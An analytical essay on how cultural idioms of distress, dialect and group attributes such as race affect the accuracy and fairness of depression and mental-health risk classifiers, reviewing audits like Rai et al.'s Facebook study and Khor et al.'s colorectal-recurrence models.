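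Relying on group membership does the most damage when a system reads the idiom into messages that don't contain it. If a user in Harare writes "my head hurts", a monitor tuned to look for *kufungisisa* might score the headache as rumination, which the user never mentioned. By contrast, a system trained to recognize the word will detect it in anyone's messages, including those of a Zimbabwean living in Norway or a foreigner who has married into a Shona family.

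Guessing is difficult even for people who know the community well. Kohrt and colleagues describe a study in the Democratic Republic of Congo that asked local informants which women at a maternity clinic had *maladi ya souci*, a "syndrome of worry". Only 41 of the 91 women they named said they had it, and only 20 of the 42 women they ruled out said they did not. The informants did no better than chance at predicting how the women would describe themselves. Some women may have hidden the condition, so their own answers are an imperfect standard. But if local people can't tell which of their neighbours would use a label, a system that guesses from an account's country code is unlikely to do better.

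### Three hard cases

The distinction is harder to apply when the meaning of a phrase depends on who is speaking. Suppose a woman in London whose parents came from Harare writes in English, "I've been thinking too much lately." She may mean what her mother would mean by *kufungisisa*, or she may mean what her English friends mean when they say it about a job interview. Her parents' origin makes the Shona meaning possible but doesn't show that she intended it.

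The surrounding words sometimes help show whether a phrase is an idiom of distress. In a study of South Asian women in Britain, which Kaiser and colleagues cite, women who spoke of "thinking and thinking" almost always mentioned *dil*, the heart, which set the idiom apart from everyday thought. A monitor could learn to look for such companion words, and this would still be knowledge of a language. If a daughter doesn't use the companion word her mother always used, it is probably best to ask her how she has been sleeping and what she has been thinking about.

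Borrowed words present a different problem because they look familiar. Women in North Indian cities speak of *tenshan*, from the English "tension". Weaver's *Tension Among Women in North India* links it to a syndrome of sudden anger, irritation, rumination and sleeplessness, often connected with conflict at home. A monitor trained on American English might classify "so much tension at home" as mild stress. Kaiser and Weaver describe Kenyans who have blended the borrowed terms "depression" and "anxiety" with local ideas of distress, so even a diagnostic term may not have its clinical meaning.

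If the rest of the message is in Hindi, the language shows which sense of "tension" is meant. If the whole message is in English, the user's location may be the only clue. Using location here seems reasonable because it helps to interpret a word the person wrote, rather than to judge the person's condition. But it should only add a possible reading, because plenty of people in Delhi use the word as Americans do.

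Translation causes the same trouble for idioms as for the Chinese word *nanshou*. "Thinking too much" is itself an English translation of dozens of phrases with different associations, and a translation program might turn some of them into "worrying" or "overthinking". Organizations can also change the meaning of a whole concept. Nichter discusses an ethnography of Liberia in which aid groups recast a local illness called open mole as a form of PTSD, depression or anxiety that medication could treat. Liberians then learned to tell stories that fitted the diagnosis and got them the drugs. Chatbot users could similarly learn which phrases bring help, and eventually the phrases would no longer mean what they did in the training data.

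### Asking the person

In a 2006 essay, *Anthropology in the Clinic*, Arthur Kleinman, who had studied neurasthenia in Hunan, and the anthropologist Peter Benson objected to lists of cultural traits. They argued that doctors' training in "cultural competency" often treats culture as a fixed set of beliefs that comes with a patient's ethnicity. They described a Mexican man in California who was not bringing his HIV-positive son to the clinic regularly. The clinicians assumed that he had a very different cultural understanding of the disease, but he understood it well. He was a poorly paid bus driver who often worked late shifts and had no time for the appointments. They recommended asking patients what the illness means to them and what is at stake in their lives.

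Their objection applies strongly to a monitor given the generalization "Mexican users tend to believe X". It applies less to a monitor given the meaning of *ataque de nervios*, because asking a patient an open question helps little if the doctor doesn't recognize the idiom in the reply.

The Cultural Formulation Interview, a set of 16 questions in the American diagnostic manual DSM-5 (2013), standardizes this kind of questioning. The clinician asks how patients would describe the problem to family or friends, what they think caused it, and whether any part of their background makes a difference to it. This lets patients decide whether their background is relevant.

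*Feasibility, acceptability and clinical utility of the Cultural Formulation Interview* (Lewis-Fernández, Aggarwal and Lam) reports on the interview's international field trial, in which 318 patients and 75 clinicians rated it. Both groups judged it feasible, acceptable and useful. Clinicians were more doubtful about fitting it into their work, but their ratings improved after conducting one interview. These ratings don't show whether the interview leads to more accurate diagnoses or finds suicidal patients whom a standard interview would miss.

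A chatbot could ask similar questions without guessing the user's ethnicity first, but a monitor that silently scores school essays or clinical notes can't.

### Two systems built on idioms

*Finetuning Large Language Models for Automated Depression Screening in Nigerian Pidgin English* (Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues, 2026) describes a screener that works from the user's own words. The researchers recorded 432 spoken responses from Nigerians aged 18 to 40 to prompts such as "tell me about your eating patterns". The prompts follow the nine items of the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. Psychologists, linguists and native speakers then gave each response a severity score from 0 to 3 and marked whether the speaker meant an expression literally. For instance, they took "my head just dey heavy" to mean low energy or mental fatigue. Having people separate literal from idiomatic uses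 is a good design, because some speakers who say their head is heavy are describing a headache.

The team trained three language models on these examples and tested them on 42 held-out responses. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had a reported accuracy of 94.5%, compared with 82.7% and 71.8% for the two smaller models. None of these percentages matches a whole number of correct answers out of 42, so they may be averages or come from a different count. Even if GPT-4.1 got 40 of the 42 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 84% to 99%.

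A model's answer counted as right if it matched the annotators' scores, but nobody checked those scores against a clinical diagnosis. PHQ-9 scores depend on how often a person has had each problem over the past two weeks, so an annotator who hears about one bad night has to guess the frequency. Olufadewa and colleagues also give no results for the same models without the idiom training, so the study can't show how much the idioms helped. GPT-4.1 may have understood many of them already.

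GPT-4.1 also correctly escalated 100% of responses about self-harm, but the study doesn't report how many there were. If the 42 test responses were spread evenly over the nine topics, only about five would be on self-harm, although the safety test may have used others. The study is best read as a demonstration that a model can reproduce local experts' reading of Pidgin. It doesn't measure how many depressed Nigerians the screener would find or how many healthy ones it would flag.

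A project for Indian languages is at an earlier stage. *Cross-Lingual Mental Health Ontologies for Indian Languages* (Kandala, Kandala and colleagues, 2025) proposes an ontology, or structured map of concepts, that links everyday expressions of distress to each other and to clinical terms. A language model would suggest the links, and native speakers, clinicians and anthropologists would check them. If the experts still disagreed about an expression, the map would keep both interpretations. It would also record when a phrase is not a sign of illness. For example, its entry for a Hindi sentence meaning "I am feeling anxious" notes that the feeling may match symptoms of anxiety if it persists but is "not diagnostic in isolation". This design fits the reviews' findings about idioms much better than a word list that assigns each phrase one diagnosis.

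Several of the proposal's examples are not really idioms. *Mujhe mansik tanaav mehsoos ho raha hai* is ordinary Hindi for "I feel mentally stressed", which a competent translator can handle without an ontology. *Man ka bhoj*, a burden on the mind or heart, is a better example. Mixed sentences such as *tension ho rahi hai* are even harder to translate because the borrowed English word looks familiar but is used differently in Hindi.

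Kandala and colleagues set a target for agreement between annotators and plan to have experts and communities review the map, but they report no results. High agreement would show that annotators read the phrases the same way. To learn whether the map helps a risk monitor, researchers would have to run the monitor with and without the map and compare the errors in each language.

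## Audits of depression classifiers across race, gender and country

Most depression classifiers learn which words go with depression from their training data, without a map of idioms or any input for race or nationality. If most of the people in that data belong to one group, the classifier learns that group's signs of depression and applies them to everyone. The best-known sign is the word "I", which many studies have found depressed people use more often. Psychologists usually take this to mean that depression turns a person's attention inward.

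A fairness audit compares a system's errors between groups to check whether the signs of depression it has learned work equally well for everyone. Few researchers run these audits. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, a review of work from 2019 to 2024, found that only 5 of 201 papers raised the question of fairness between groups.

### Facebook posts by Black and White Americans

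Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, studied 868 Facebook users in the United States, half of them Black and half White. The two groups were similar in age and gender. Each person filled in the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and shared their status updates. In the whole sample, people with higher depression scores used "I", "me" and "my" more often, as earlier studies had found, but when the team separated the groups, this held only for White users. Black users used "I" more often overall, but equally often whether or not they were depressed. Their use of the word varied about as much from person to person as White users' did, so a lack of variation can't explain why it wasn't linked to depression.

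The team also grouped words that tend to occur together into topics, and found 23 negative topics associated with depression in the whole sample. The association differed significantly by race for five of them: not belonging, self-criticism, worthlessness, feeling like an anxious outsider, and despair. Each of these rose with depression scores among White users but not among Black users. The team found no significant difference for the other 18, which included emptiness and disgust, so Black users' negative words may still carry some information about depression. Depressed Western patients express more self-criticism than depressed Chinese patients, but self-criticism did not rise with depression among Black users in this American sample.

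Rai and colleagues then trained one model on White users' posts and another on a similar amount of text from Black users, and tested each on people who were not in its training data. They did this first with word counts and topics, and then with BERT, an early language model that turns text into lists of numbers. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual PHQ-9 scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

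| Model | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| Words and topics, trained on White users | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Words and topics, trained on Black users | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| BERT, trained on White users | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| BERT, trained on Black users | 0.16 | 0.06 |

Based on its squared correlation, the best model accounts for about 15% of the variation in scores among White users and less than 2% among Black users. Even 15% is too little to base an alert on. Rai told Science News that the team re-ran the experiment many times because they thought they were "doing something wrong".

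The Black-trained model's result matters most for the debate over cultural features. If a classifier fails Black users, a designer might add race as an input or train a separate model for them, so that it weights their words differently. Here the separate model did no better on Black users than the White-trained one. New weights can help when a group shows familiar signs at a different rate, but not when the signs are missing from the posts or the model can't detect them. Lowering the threshold for Black users would not help much either, because the score barely ranks them by depression, and a lower threshold would add false alarms almost as fast as it found cases.

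Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, found it suspicious that the Black-trained model did better on White users (0.20) than on Black users (0.13), since models normally do best on the group they were trained on. Wang also criticized the paper for omitting details needed to find the cause, such as the sizes of the training and test sets. The result is probably less puzzling than it looks, because with 434 people in each group, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.11 to 0.29 for White users and 0.03 to 0.22 for Black users, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the model may have learned faint signs from Black users that White users show more strongly. The drop from 0.39 to 0.13, by contrast, is far too large to be due to chance.

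### Competing explanations

Rai suggested to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, that models may need more data to learn how depression shows in Black users' language. The same number of White users was enough to reach 0.39, so the sample wasn't too small in general, but it may have been too small for a more varied group. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, notes that Black Americans differ widely in education, income, family structure and cultural identity. Even so, more data would help only if Black users' posts contain signs of depression.

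The models may also have been too weak. Wang argues that the team should have retrained BERT for the task instead of using its output as is, and De Freitas argues that newer models were trained on far more text by Black writers. Neither critic tested a better model on these posts. The objection is partly persuasive, but the same methods did detect depression in White users.

De Freitas's main explanation is that the users held back. Facebook posts are public, many people consider it shameful to disclose a mental illness, and Black users may also expect prejudice, so they may discuss it only in private. Rai also suggested that stigma might be a reason. This explanation fits the results better than the others, because if users held back, any model would find little in their posts, regardless of whose posts it was trained on. If the explanation is right, a monitor reading private chatbot messages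 should do better, but nobody seems to have tested this with matched groups.

Rai and colleagues also considered whether "I" might mean different things to Black and European Americans. They cite research suggesting that European Americans tend to see themselves as independent individuals, while Black Americans combine this with a more social sense of self. This may explain the result for the pronoun, but not the results for the five topics or the failure of models that used every word.

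In languages other than English, use of "I" can be a poor sign of depression. *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* found that it contributed little, perhaps because writers on the platform Weibo often leave out the subject of a sentence. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no link with severity in Korean, whose speakers also tend to drop pronouns. Yet Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms*, found that students with symptoms did say "I" more when researchers asked them to recall a bad memory. The two Chinese studies differed even though the grammar was the same, so the setting probably matters too. Other signs seem more consistent across languages. *Detecting depression in speech using verbal behavior analysis* found that depressed speakers from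 Northern Ireland, Italy and Russia used fewer words and a more negative tone than healthy speakers.

The last possibility is that the PHQ-9 measures depression less well in Black participants, for example through differential item functioning. If the extra error is random, its effect follows a simple formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

A questionnaire's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. If language reveals depression equally well in both groups, shrinking a correlation of 0.39 to 0.13 would require the questionnaire to be only (0.13/0.39)², or about a ninth, as reliable among Black users as among White users. A gap that large is hard to believe for a standard questionnaire, so unequal measurement may have contributed to the difference but is unlikely to explain all of it.

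The finding on race still comes mainly from one sample and one platform. A later paper, *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features*, calls it "emerging evidence".

### Reading anger into a dialect

A monitor can overlook people whose signs it has not learned, but it can also raise false alarms because of signs it has learned. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested emotion classifiers on 875 tweets from Los Angeles, half of them rich in features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). For those tweets, the judgment of African American annotators who speak the dialect counted as correct. Among tweets without anger, SpanEmo, a popular classifier, detected anger in 60% of those in AAVE and 25% of those in general American English.

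The models' judgments followed profanity more closely than the dialect speakers' judgments did. Annotators from outside the community made a similar mistake, so training on their labels would introduce label bias. Only three annotators spoke AAVE, and the tweets date from 2010 to 2014, so the exact rates may not hold today. The error matters for depression classifiers because some count angry words and swearing as signs of illness. Such a classifier could miss a depressed Black user whose posts lack the expected use of "I", and flag a healthy one who was swearing while joking with a friend.

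### Twitter classifiers by race and gender

Three years before Rai's study, Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021) found in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* that "I" and "we" were not signs of depression in every group. They audited classifiers trained on two collections of Twitter users, CLPsych (950 people) and Multitask (2,800). Half the people in each had written that they had been diagnosed with depression. White users were over-represented in both, and the CLPsych training set contained no Hispanic men.

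The team scored the classifiers by F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value:

F1 = 2 × (sensitivity × positive predictive value) / (sensitivity + positive predictive value)

On CLPsych, F1 was 0.41 for women of color and 0.77 for White women, where 1 is a perfect score. On Multitask, it was 0.45 for men of color, 0.83 for White men and 0.84 for White women, and highest for women of color at 0.91. This reversal suggests that the results depend heavily on who was in each dataset. F1 also falls when fewer members of a group have the condition, even if the classifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The scores come from a simple statistical method that newer models have surpassed and are mainly of historical interest, but the experiments on what caused the gaps remain more relevant.

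Aguirre and colleagues first trained depression classifiers on equal numbers of users from each group. The classifiers still had higher error rates for people of color, so underrepresentation in the data was not the only problem. After data from the other groups ran out, adding White users continued to improve results for those groups, which means at least some signs of depression carry over between groups.

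Next they balanced the Multitask dataset evenly across demographic groups. The F1 for men of color rose only from 0.45 to 0.48, while it fell from 0.84 to 0.69 for White women and from 0.83 to 0.68 for White men. The gap narrowed mostly because the classifier got worse for White users. Balancing the groups to match national estimates of depression raised the F1 for men of color to between 0.54 and 0.56 and lowered the other groups' scores less. Giving the classifier race and gender as features did not significantly change its performance, in line with Rai's later result for separate training.

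Aguirre and colleagues had to infer race and gender from users' language. Their classifier was about 82% accurate for race, though they kept only the most confident cases. The depression labels may be a bigger problem because they depend on users announcing a diagnosis. Black and Hispanic Americans are less likely to receive treatment for depression, so fewer of them may have a diagnosis to announce. A depressed person without one could end up among the healthy controls, and the audit would then count a correct alert as a mistake. How common depression is in each group is also uncertain. Of two national surveys the team used, one found no difference by race, and the other found depression 1.25 times as common among White Americans.

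### English speakers in seven countries

Ali, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse Perspectives, Divergent Models*, tested whether classifiers trained on the usual Twitter collections would work for English-language users in other countries. Their sample had 267 depressed users in seven countries and 264 controls. To find the depressed users, they searched for phrases such as "I am depressed" and checked by hand that the writers meant it. Their most sensitive classifier was MentalLongformer, a language model adapted to mental health text. It found 90% of the depressed users in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, but only 48% of those in India, Nigeria, the Philippines and South Africa.

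The researchers conclude that the models perform worse in the Global South, but their figures for this classifier are more mixed. Its reported F1 and sensitivity imply that, if each region had about as many controls as depressed users, it flagged roughly three quarters of the healthy users in the three richer countries and one quarter in the other four. It gave Northern users higher scores whether or not they were depressed. An alert was more likely to be right for a Southern user (about 67%) than for a Northern one (about 55%).

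This model seems to separate depressed users from healthy ones about equally well in both regions but to give lower scores in the South, so a single threshold misses more depressed people there. A designer could correct much of that by resetting the threshold on local data. In Rai's study, by contrast, the model could hardly distinguish depressed Black users from healthy ones.

The country figures are too uncertain to rank countries. MentalLongformer detected 5 of the 15 depressed Nigerians (33%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 58%. It detected 68% of the depressed Indians and had a higher F1 for India than for the United States, although Ali and colleagues write that all their models struggled with users from Nigeria and India.

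Some of the missed posts mixed languages. One Filipino user wrote in English about feeling worthless and "dead inside", then switched to Tagalog to wish for a very long holiday. A classifier trained on English tweets can process only the English part of that message.

The search method probably makes the gap look smaller than it is, because everyone in the depressed group had described their distress in standard English phrases. The search would have missed a Zimbabwean who wrote only about thinking too much, or a Nigerian who wrote only about a heavy head.

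### Attempts to reduce bias in clinical interviews

Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025) studied interviews rather than social media in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*. They used DAIC-WOZ, a collection of 189 interviews in which an animated interviewer, controlled by a person in another room, talks to adults about their lives. They trained a neural network called Mental-RoBERTa on the transcripts and tried two ways of making it fairer.

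Both methods change the loss, the number that training tries to make small. The first replaces the average loss with that of the group the network currently handles worst:

loss = max over groups s of (average error in group s)

The second keeps the usual loss and adds a penalty for the largest gap between any two groups, with λ setting how heavily the gap counts:

loss = usual loss + λ × (largest difference in loss between two groups)

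The table shows the results by race. The researchers report sensitivity and balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity). The false alarm rates can be calculated from these two measures.

| Group (number depressed) | | No correction | Worst-group loss | Gap penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American (9) | Sensitivity | 46% | 74% | 98% |
| | False alarm rate | 4% | 29% | 85% |
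| Hispanic (3) | Sensitivity | 0% | 88% | 100% |
| | False alarm rate | 0% | 31% | 84% |
| White (21) | Sensitivity | 71% | 63% | 98% |
| | False alarm rate | 20% | 33% | 84% |

The gap penalty made the groups almost perfectly equal by flagging nearly everyone. It also scored best on the team's fairness measure, which they call equalized odds. Equalized odds normally compares both sensitivity and false alarms across groups, but theirs compares only sensitivity, so a monitor that flagged everyone would score perfectly. Junias and colleagues recognize the loss of accuracy and prefer the worst-group method. That method found more of the depressed African American and Hispanic participants, but it also raised many more false alarms for them. Among White participants, it missed more depressed people and raised more false alarms. The Hispanic figures depend on three depressed people, so very little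 can be concluded from them about Hispanic patients.

Some of the labels may also be wrong. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) used the same 189 interviews and counted 57 people above the questionnaire's usual cut-off for depression. Junias and colleagues counted only 42 depressed people in their analysis by gender, though they had left out just three participants. Unless they used a different definition, their healthy group included some people with depression.

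They also tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, by showing it one, three or five labelled interviews before asking it to classify another. With one example, its balanced accuracy was 0.84 for African American participants, 0.69 for Hispanic participants and 0.66 for White participants. The neural network had been most sensitive for White participants on the same interviews. Only nine of the African American participants were depressed, but the result suggests that the near-total failure on Facebook does not extend to Black people's language in general.

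Two rewritten prompts did little about race. One listed signs of depression for the model to look for, beginning with "I", "me" and "my" and then negative emotion words. Rai and colleagues had found that these signs depend on race, so the prompt in effect presented a cultural generalization about White Americans as general guidance. With one example, it changed nothing for African American participants, and with five, their balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.74. The other prompt added an instruction to treat people equally and avoid stereotypes. With one example, it narrowed the gap in sensitivity between men and women from seven points to three, but showing the model three examples instead narrowed the gap to two. Under every prompt, an alert for a man was much less likely to be right than an alert for a woman.

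Other teams have tried correcting a classifier after training. In *Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments*, Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues adjusted the thresholds of classifiers that analyzed faces, voices and words in 73 video interviews. This made results more equal across groups but lowered the F1 scores. No type of input was consistently the fairest. The team excluded Hispanic participants from the analysis by race because there were only two.

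Another method, adversarial debiasing, trains a model to discard information that reveals a person's group. *The Voice of Equity* (2026) tested it on a related task, detecting cognitive impairment from speech, and most of the gaps between groups barely changed. Giving under-represented groups more weight in training helped more consistently. The extra weight can help a model learn how illness sounds in those groups, which hiding a person's group does not do.

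### Audits from 2026

Recent audits use newer models, and some have better labels. In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 555 interviews about stressful experiences and compared the models' predictions with diagnoses from structured clinical interviews. On depression, all five models were 3 to 8 percentage points less accurate for non-White than for White participants, and 5 to 17 points less accurate for women than for men. Accuracy on PTSD barely differed by race.

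Accuracy is a poor measure here. Only 14.6% of the participants had depression, so a model that always predicted "no" would be right about 85% of the time, and the best of the five models reached 86%. Lower accuracy for one group could mean more missed cases, more false alarms, or more depression in that group. Only about 120 participants were non-White, and Zhu and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive. The five models all used data from the same participants, so their agreement does not count as five separate findings.

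The study also looked at the reasons one model, GPT-4.1 Mini, gave for its verdicts. It tended to answer "no" when its explanation mentioned that a person was coping or had support from others. When it missed people with anxiety disorders, it had often listed their symptoms too. Such reasons may not reflect how the model reached its answer. But if people in some communities readily talk about endurance and family support even when they are seriously ill, a model with this tendency would miss more of them, a possibility Zhu and colleagues did not test.

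The language of the prompt also makes a small difference. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared English and Chinese prompts for rating depression severity. GPT-4o rated severity too low in 18.5% of cases in English and 21.7% in Chinese. Qwen3, a Chinese model, did so in 12.4% of cases in English and 15.4% in Chinese. In both languages, both models rated severity too high far more often than too low.

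Small groups still limit what audits can show. In *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection* (2026), the groups of women and men under 30 had six and seven members, and the paper warns that differences between groups may come from poor statistics. A larger study of a related condition, *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, covered 19 sites on several continents but still had wide confidence intervals for many subgroups.

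Lin's study raises a more basic doubt about audits that test only one version of a system. It combined 11 open language models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 "raters", and had each score the DAIC-WOZ interviews. Two randomly chosen raters of reasonable accuracy disagreed 40% of the time about whether to flag a person. Women in the sample reported slightly more depression than men, but 16% of the raters scored men as more depressed. Another researcher could therefore repeat an audit on the same interviews with an equally defensible prompt and reach the opposite conclusion about which gender the system rates as more depressed.

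Some of the choices Lin varied could easily affect cultural groups differently. Telling a model to count only the symptoms a person explicitly reports lowered the typical share of people flagged by 27 percentage points, and most of those no longer flagged would probably be people who hint at distress. Raters also flagged talkative people more often than their questionnaire scores justified. Lin did not compare racial groups. The models tested were small enough to run on a local workstation, so the largest models may be more consistent.

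Much of the disagreement arose because some raters gave everyone higher scores than other raters did. Resetting each rater's threshold using questionnaire results from 40 local people raised accuracy from 61% to 75% and cut disagreement from 40% to 20%. The same adjustment would work for the classifier in Ali's study but not for the models in Rai's, because moving a threshold doesn't change the order of the scores.

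## When group information improves a prediction and when it harms a group

When a sign of distress means different things in two groups, a designer can go beyond resetting the threshold and tell the monitor which group a person belongs to. Suppose that 1,000 users mention chest pain. Of these, 900 belong to a majority group in which 10% of such users are at risk, and 100 belong to a minority in which 30% are. A model that sees only the symptom gives everyone the average:

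(90 + 30) / 1,000 = 12%

That figure is nearly right for the majority but far too low for the minority. A model that also receives the group attribute can learn a separate figure for each group.

The economist Charles Manski argues that a predictor only has to be statistically associated with the outcome to be useful, whatever the reason for the association. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) restates this argument as his answer to those who want race removed from medical risk models because it is a social construct.

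*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) reports a real example from cancer screening. Having a relative with colorectal cancer normally raises a person's risk, but family histories are often less complete for Black Americans. Among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, a reported family history raised the odds of developing the cancer within ten years by 74% for White participants and not at all for Black participants. A model without race gave family history a single weight, between the values for the two groups, and underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race to the model raised the Black share of the half of participants with the higher predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%.

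Most of that shift probably had little to do with family history, which only 6.7% of participants reported. Among people who reported none, Black participants had 38% higher odds of cancer than White participants, and the model could now account for this difference. The model became only slightly better at ranking people by risk. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random person who develops the condition above a random person who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Black participants, the AUC rose from 0.608 to 0.611.

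### A true generalization that makes a poor feature

Zink and colleagues' model learned from data how family history related to risk in each group. A designer who starts from a cultural generalization usually knows only that distressed members of one group show a sign more often, which isn't enough to decide how much weight to give the sign.

In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 10,000 people, 5% of whom are at risk. Among people at risk, 60% in group A and 50% in group B mention pain or exhaustion. Among people not at risk, 45% in group A and 30% in group B do. A designer who knows only the at-risk figures might make the monitor give more weight to such mentions in group A.

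| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| At risk and mention it | 300 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
| Not at risk and mention it | 4,275 of 9,500 | 2,850 of 9,500 |
| Positive predictive value of a mention | 300 / 4,575 = 6.6% | 250 / 3,100 = 8.1% |

The generalization about group A is true, yet a mention of pain is weaker evidence of risk there. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio:

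P(mention | at risk) / P(mention | not at risk)

The ratio is 60/45, or about 1.33, in group A and 50/30, or about 1.67, in group B. The studies of depressed Chinese patients mostly provide evidence about the numerator.

A model trained on accurate data with the group attribute would get these weights right, but that could also hurt group A. If the operator flags everyone whose risk is at least 7%, a monitor without the attribute flags everyone who mentions pain, because each gets a score of 550/7,675, or 7.2%. With the attribute, the score for people in group A who mention pain falls to 6.6%, and the monitor flags none of them. It misses 300 at-risk people it would have caught, but spares 4,275 others a false alarm. A real monitor would have other features to go on, so the change would be less extreme, but more accurate scores can still lower the monitor's sensitivity for a group.

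### Fair use of a group attribute

Designers therefore have to check how an attribute affects each group. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) proposes two conditions for "fair use". They compare the error rate R of a group g under three arrangements: a model that uses the group's true attribute (h_g), a model trained without the attribute (h_0), and the first model when members of g report another group g′ (h_g′).

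- Rationality: R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_0). Each group does at least as well as it would under a model without the attribute.
- Envy-freeness: R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_g′). No group would do better by reporting that it was another group.

If either condition fails, some people have a reason to hide or misstate who they are. The conditions are fairly weak, since a model can meet both and still make far more errors for one group than another.

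An invented example in the paper shows how an attribute that improves a model overall can fail a group completely. The task is to predict which of 101 people have a condition.

| Group | People | With the condition | Errors without age and sex | Errors with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
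| Total | 101 | 50 | 50 | 24 |

Without age and sex, the best model predicts that nobody has the condition and makes 50 errors. Adding age and sex cuts the errors to 24, but all 24 affect young women, for whom the simpler model made none. Young women would get correct predictions by claiming to be older men, so the model breaks both conditions.

The problem is that the model can only add one amount to a person's score for being young and another for being female. Let b be the score of an older man, y the amount for youth and f the amount for being female, with a positive score meaning "has the condition". To classify the other three groups correctly, the model needs b < 0, b + y > 0 and b + f > 0. A young woman's score is then

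b + y + f = (b + y) + (b + f) − b > 0

and the model wrongly flags her. A model of this kind has to get at least one of the four groups wrong, and training settles on young women because they are the smallest group. Giving the model a separate term for each combination of age and sex would solve the problem. A monitor that adds some points for nationality and others for age could fail the elderly members of one nationality in the same way.

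Suriyakumar and colleagues found similar harms in clinical data. Adding age and sex to a model for detecting sleep apnea in 1,152 patients lowered the overall error from 20.4% to 19.4%. The error fell most for women under 30, from 38.1% to 26.8%, but it rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30.

Those figures come from the patients the team trained the model on. In the main experiments, which used new patients, the same approach raised overall error for sleep apnea by about one point. Training a separate model for each group lowered it by seven points, though one group's error still rose by 7.8 points. In four of six clinical datasets, the standard way of adding group attributes broke a fair-use condition for at least one group, judged by error rates. The team used a lenient 10% significance level, so some of these harms may be due to chance.

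Suriyakumar and colleagues also tested race in a model that predicts which patients with acute kidney injury will die in intensive care. Adding race and sex lowered the error by 8.1 points for White men but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men of other races. Men in this last group would have received better predictions if they had reported any other race. For Black women, the model with race and sex was wrong 55.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. A model trained only on Black women's records outperformed the one without race and sex by 33 points. The test set had only about 400 patients, so the figures for single groups are rough. The researchers recommend using race only where there is evidence that it improves predictions, and using whichever model works best for each group.

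### Four ways of handling race

A designer can leave race out of a risk model, add it as another predictor, let it change the weight of every other predictor (using interactions), or fit a separate model for each group. Developers of suicide-risk models such as REACH VET face the same choice. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) tested all four approaches on data from 4,230 Californians who had surgery for colorectal cancer.

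The models predicted whether the cancer would return within three years. The cancer returned in 9.5% of White patients and in 12.5% to 13.8% of patients in the other groups. The researchers flagged everyone with a predicted risk of at least 5%, because missing a recurrence is much worse than ordering an unnecessary test. The table shows the share of recurrences each model missed and the share of patients without a recurrence it flagged.

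| Model | | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race left out | Missed | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| | False alarms | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| Race added | Missed | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| | False alarms | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |
| Interactions | Missed | 8.1% | 8.5% | 10.2% | 7.6% |
| | False alarms | 63.7% | 64.6% | 82.6% | 70.6% |
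| Separate models | Missed | 8.4% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 9.5% |
| | False alarms | 61.6% | 69.0% | 85.7% | 70.6% |

Adding race to the model reduced missed recurrences and increased false alarms for every minority group, and did the reverse for White patients. Among the 490 Asian and Pacific Islander patients, this meant roughly five more recurrences found and 75 more false alarms. The predicted risks also became better calibrated for Black patients. But the model became no better at distinguishing patients who would have a recurrence from those who would not. Its AUC stayed at 0.75 overall and fell from 0.79 to 0.76 for Black patients. Adding race mostly raised or lowered the predicted risks of whole groups, which had much the same effect as using a different threshold for each group.

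Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer on several measures. The evidence is good for calibration and weaker for missed recurrences. The gap in missed recurrences between the best and worst groups narrowed only from 8.9 to 7.6 points, with wide confidence intervals. The gap in false alarms grew from 5.6 to 17.8 points.

Some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) points doctors to a theorem from computer science. If groups differ in how often an outcome occurs, then except in special cases, a score cannot both mean the same risk in every group and produce equal rates of missed cases and false alarms across groups.

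Adding interactions or fitting a separate model for each group lowered the overall AUC to 0.73 and made calibration especially poor for Asian and Pacific Islander patients. Khor and colleagues think the groups were too small for the extra detail to help. For Hispanic patients, following everyone up closely would have had a higher net benefit (cases found weighed against false alarms) than using any of the four models.

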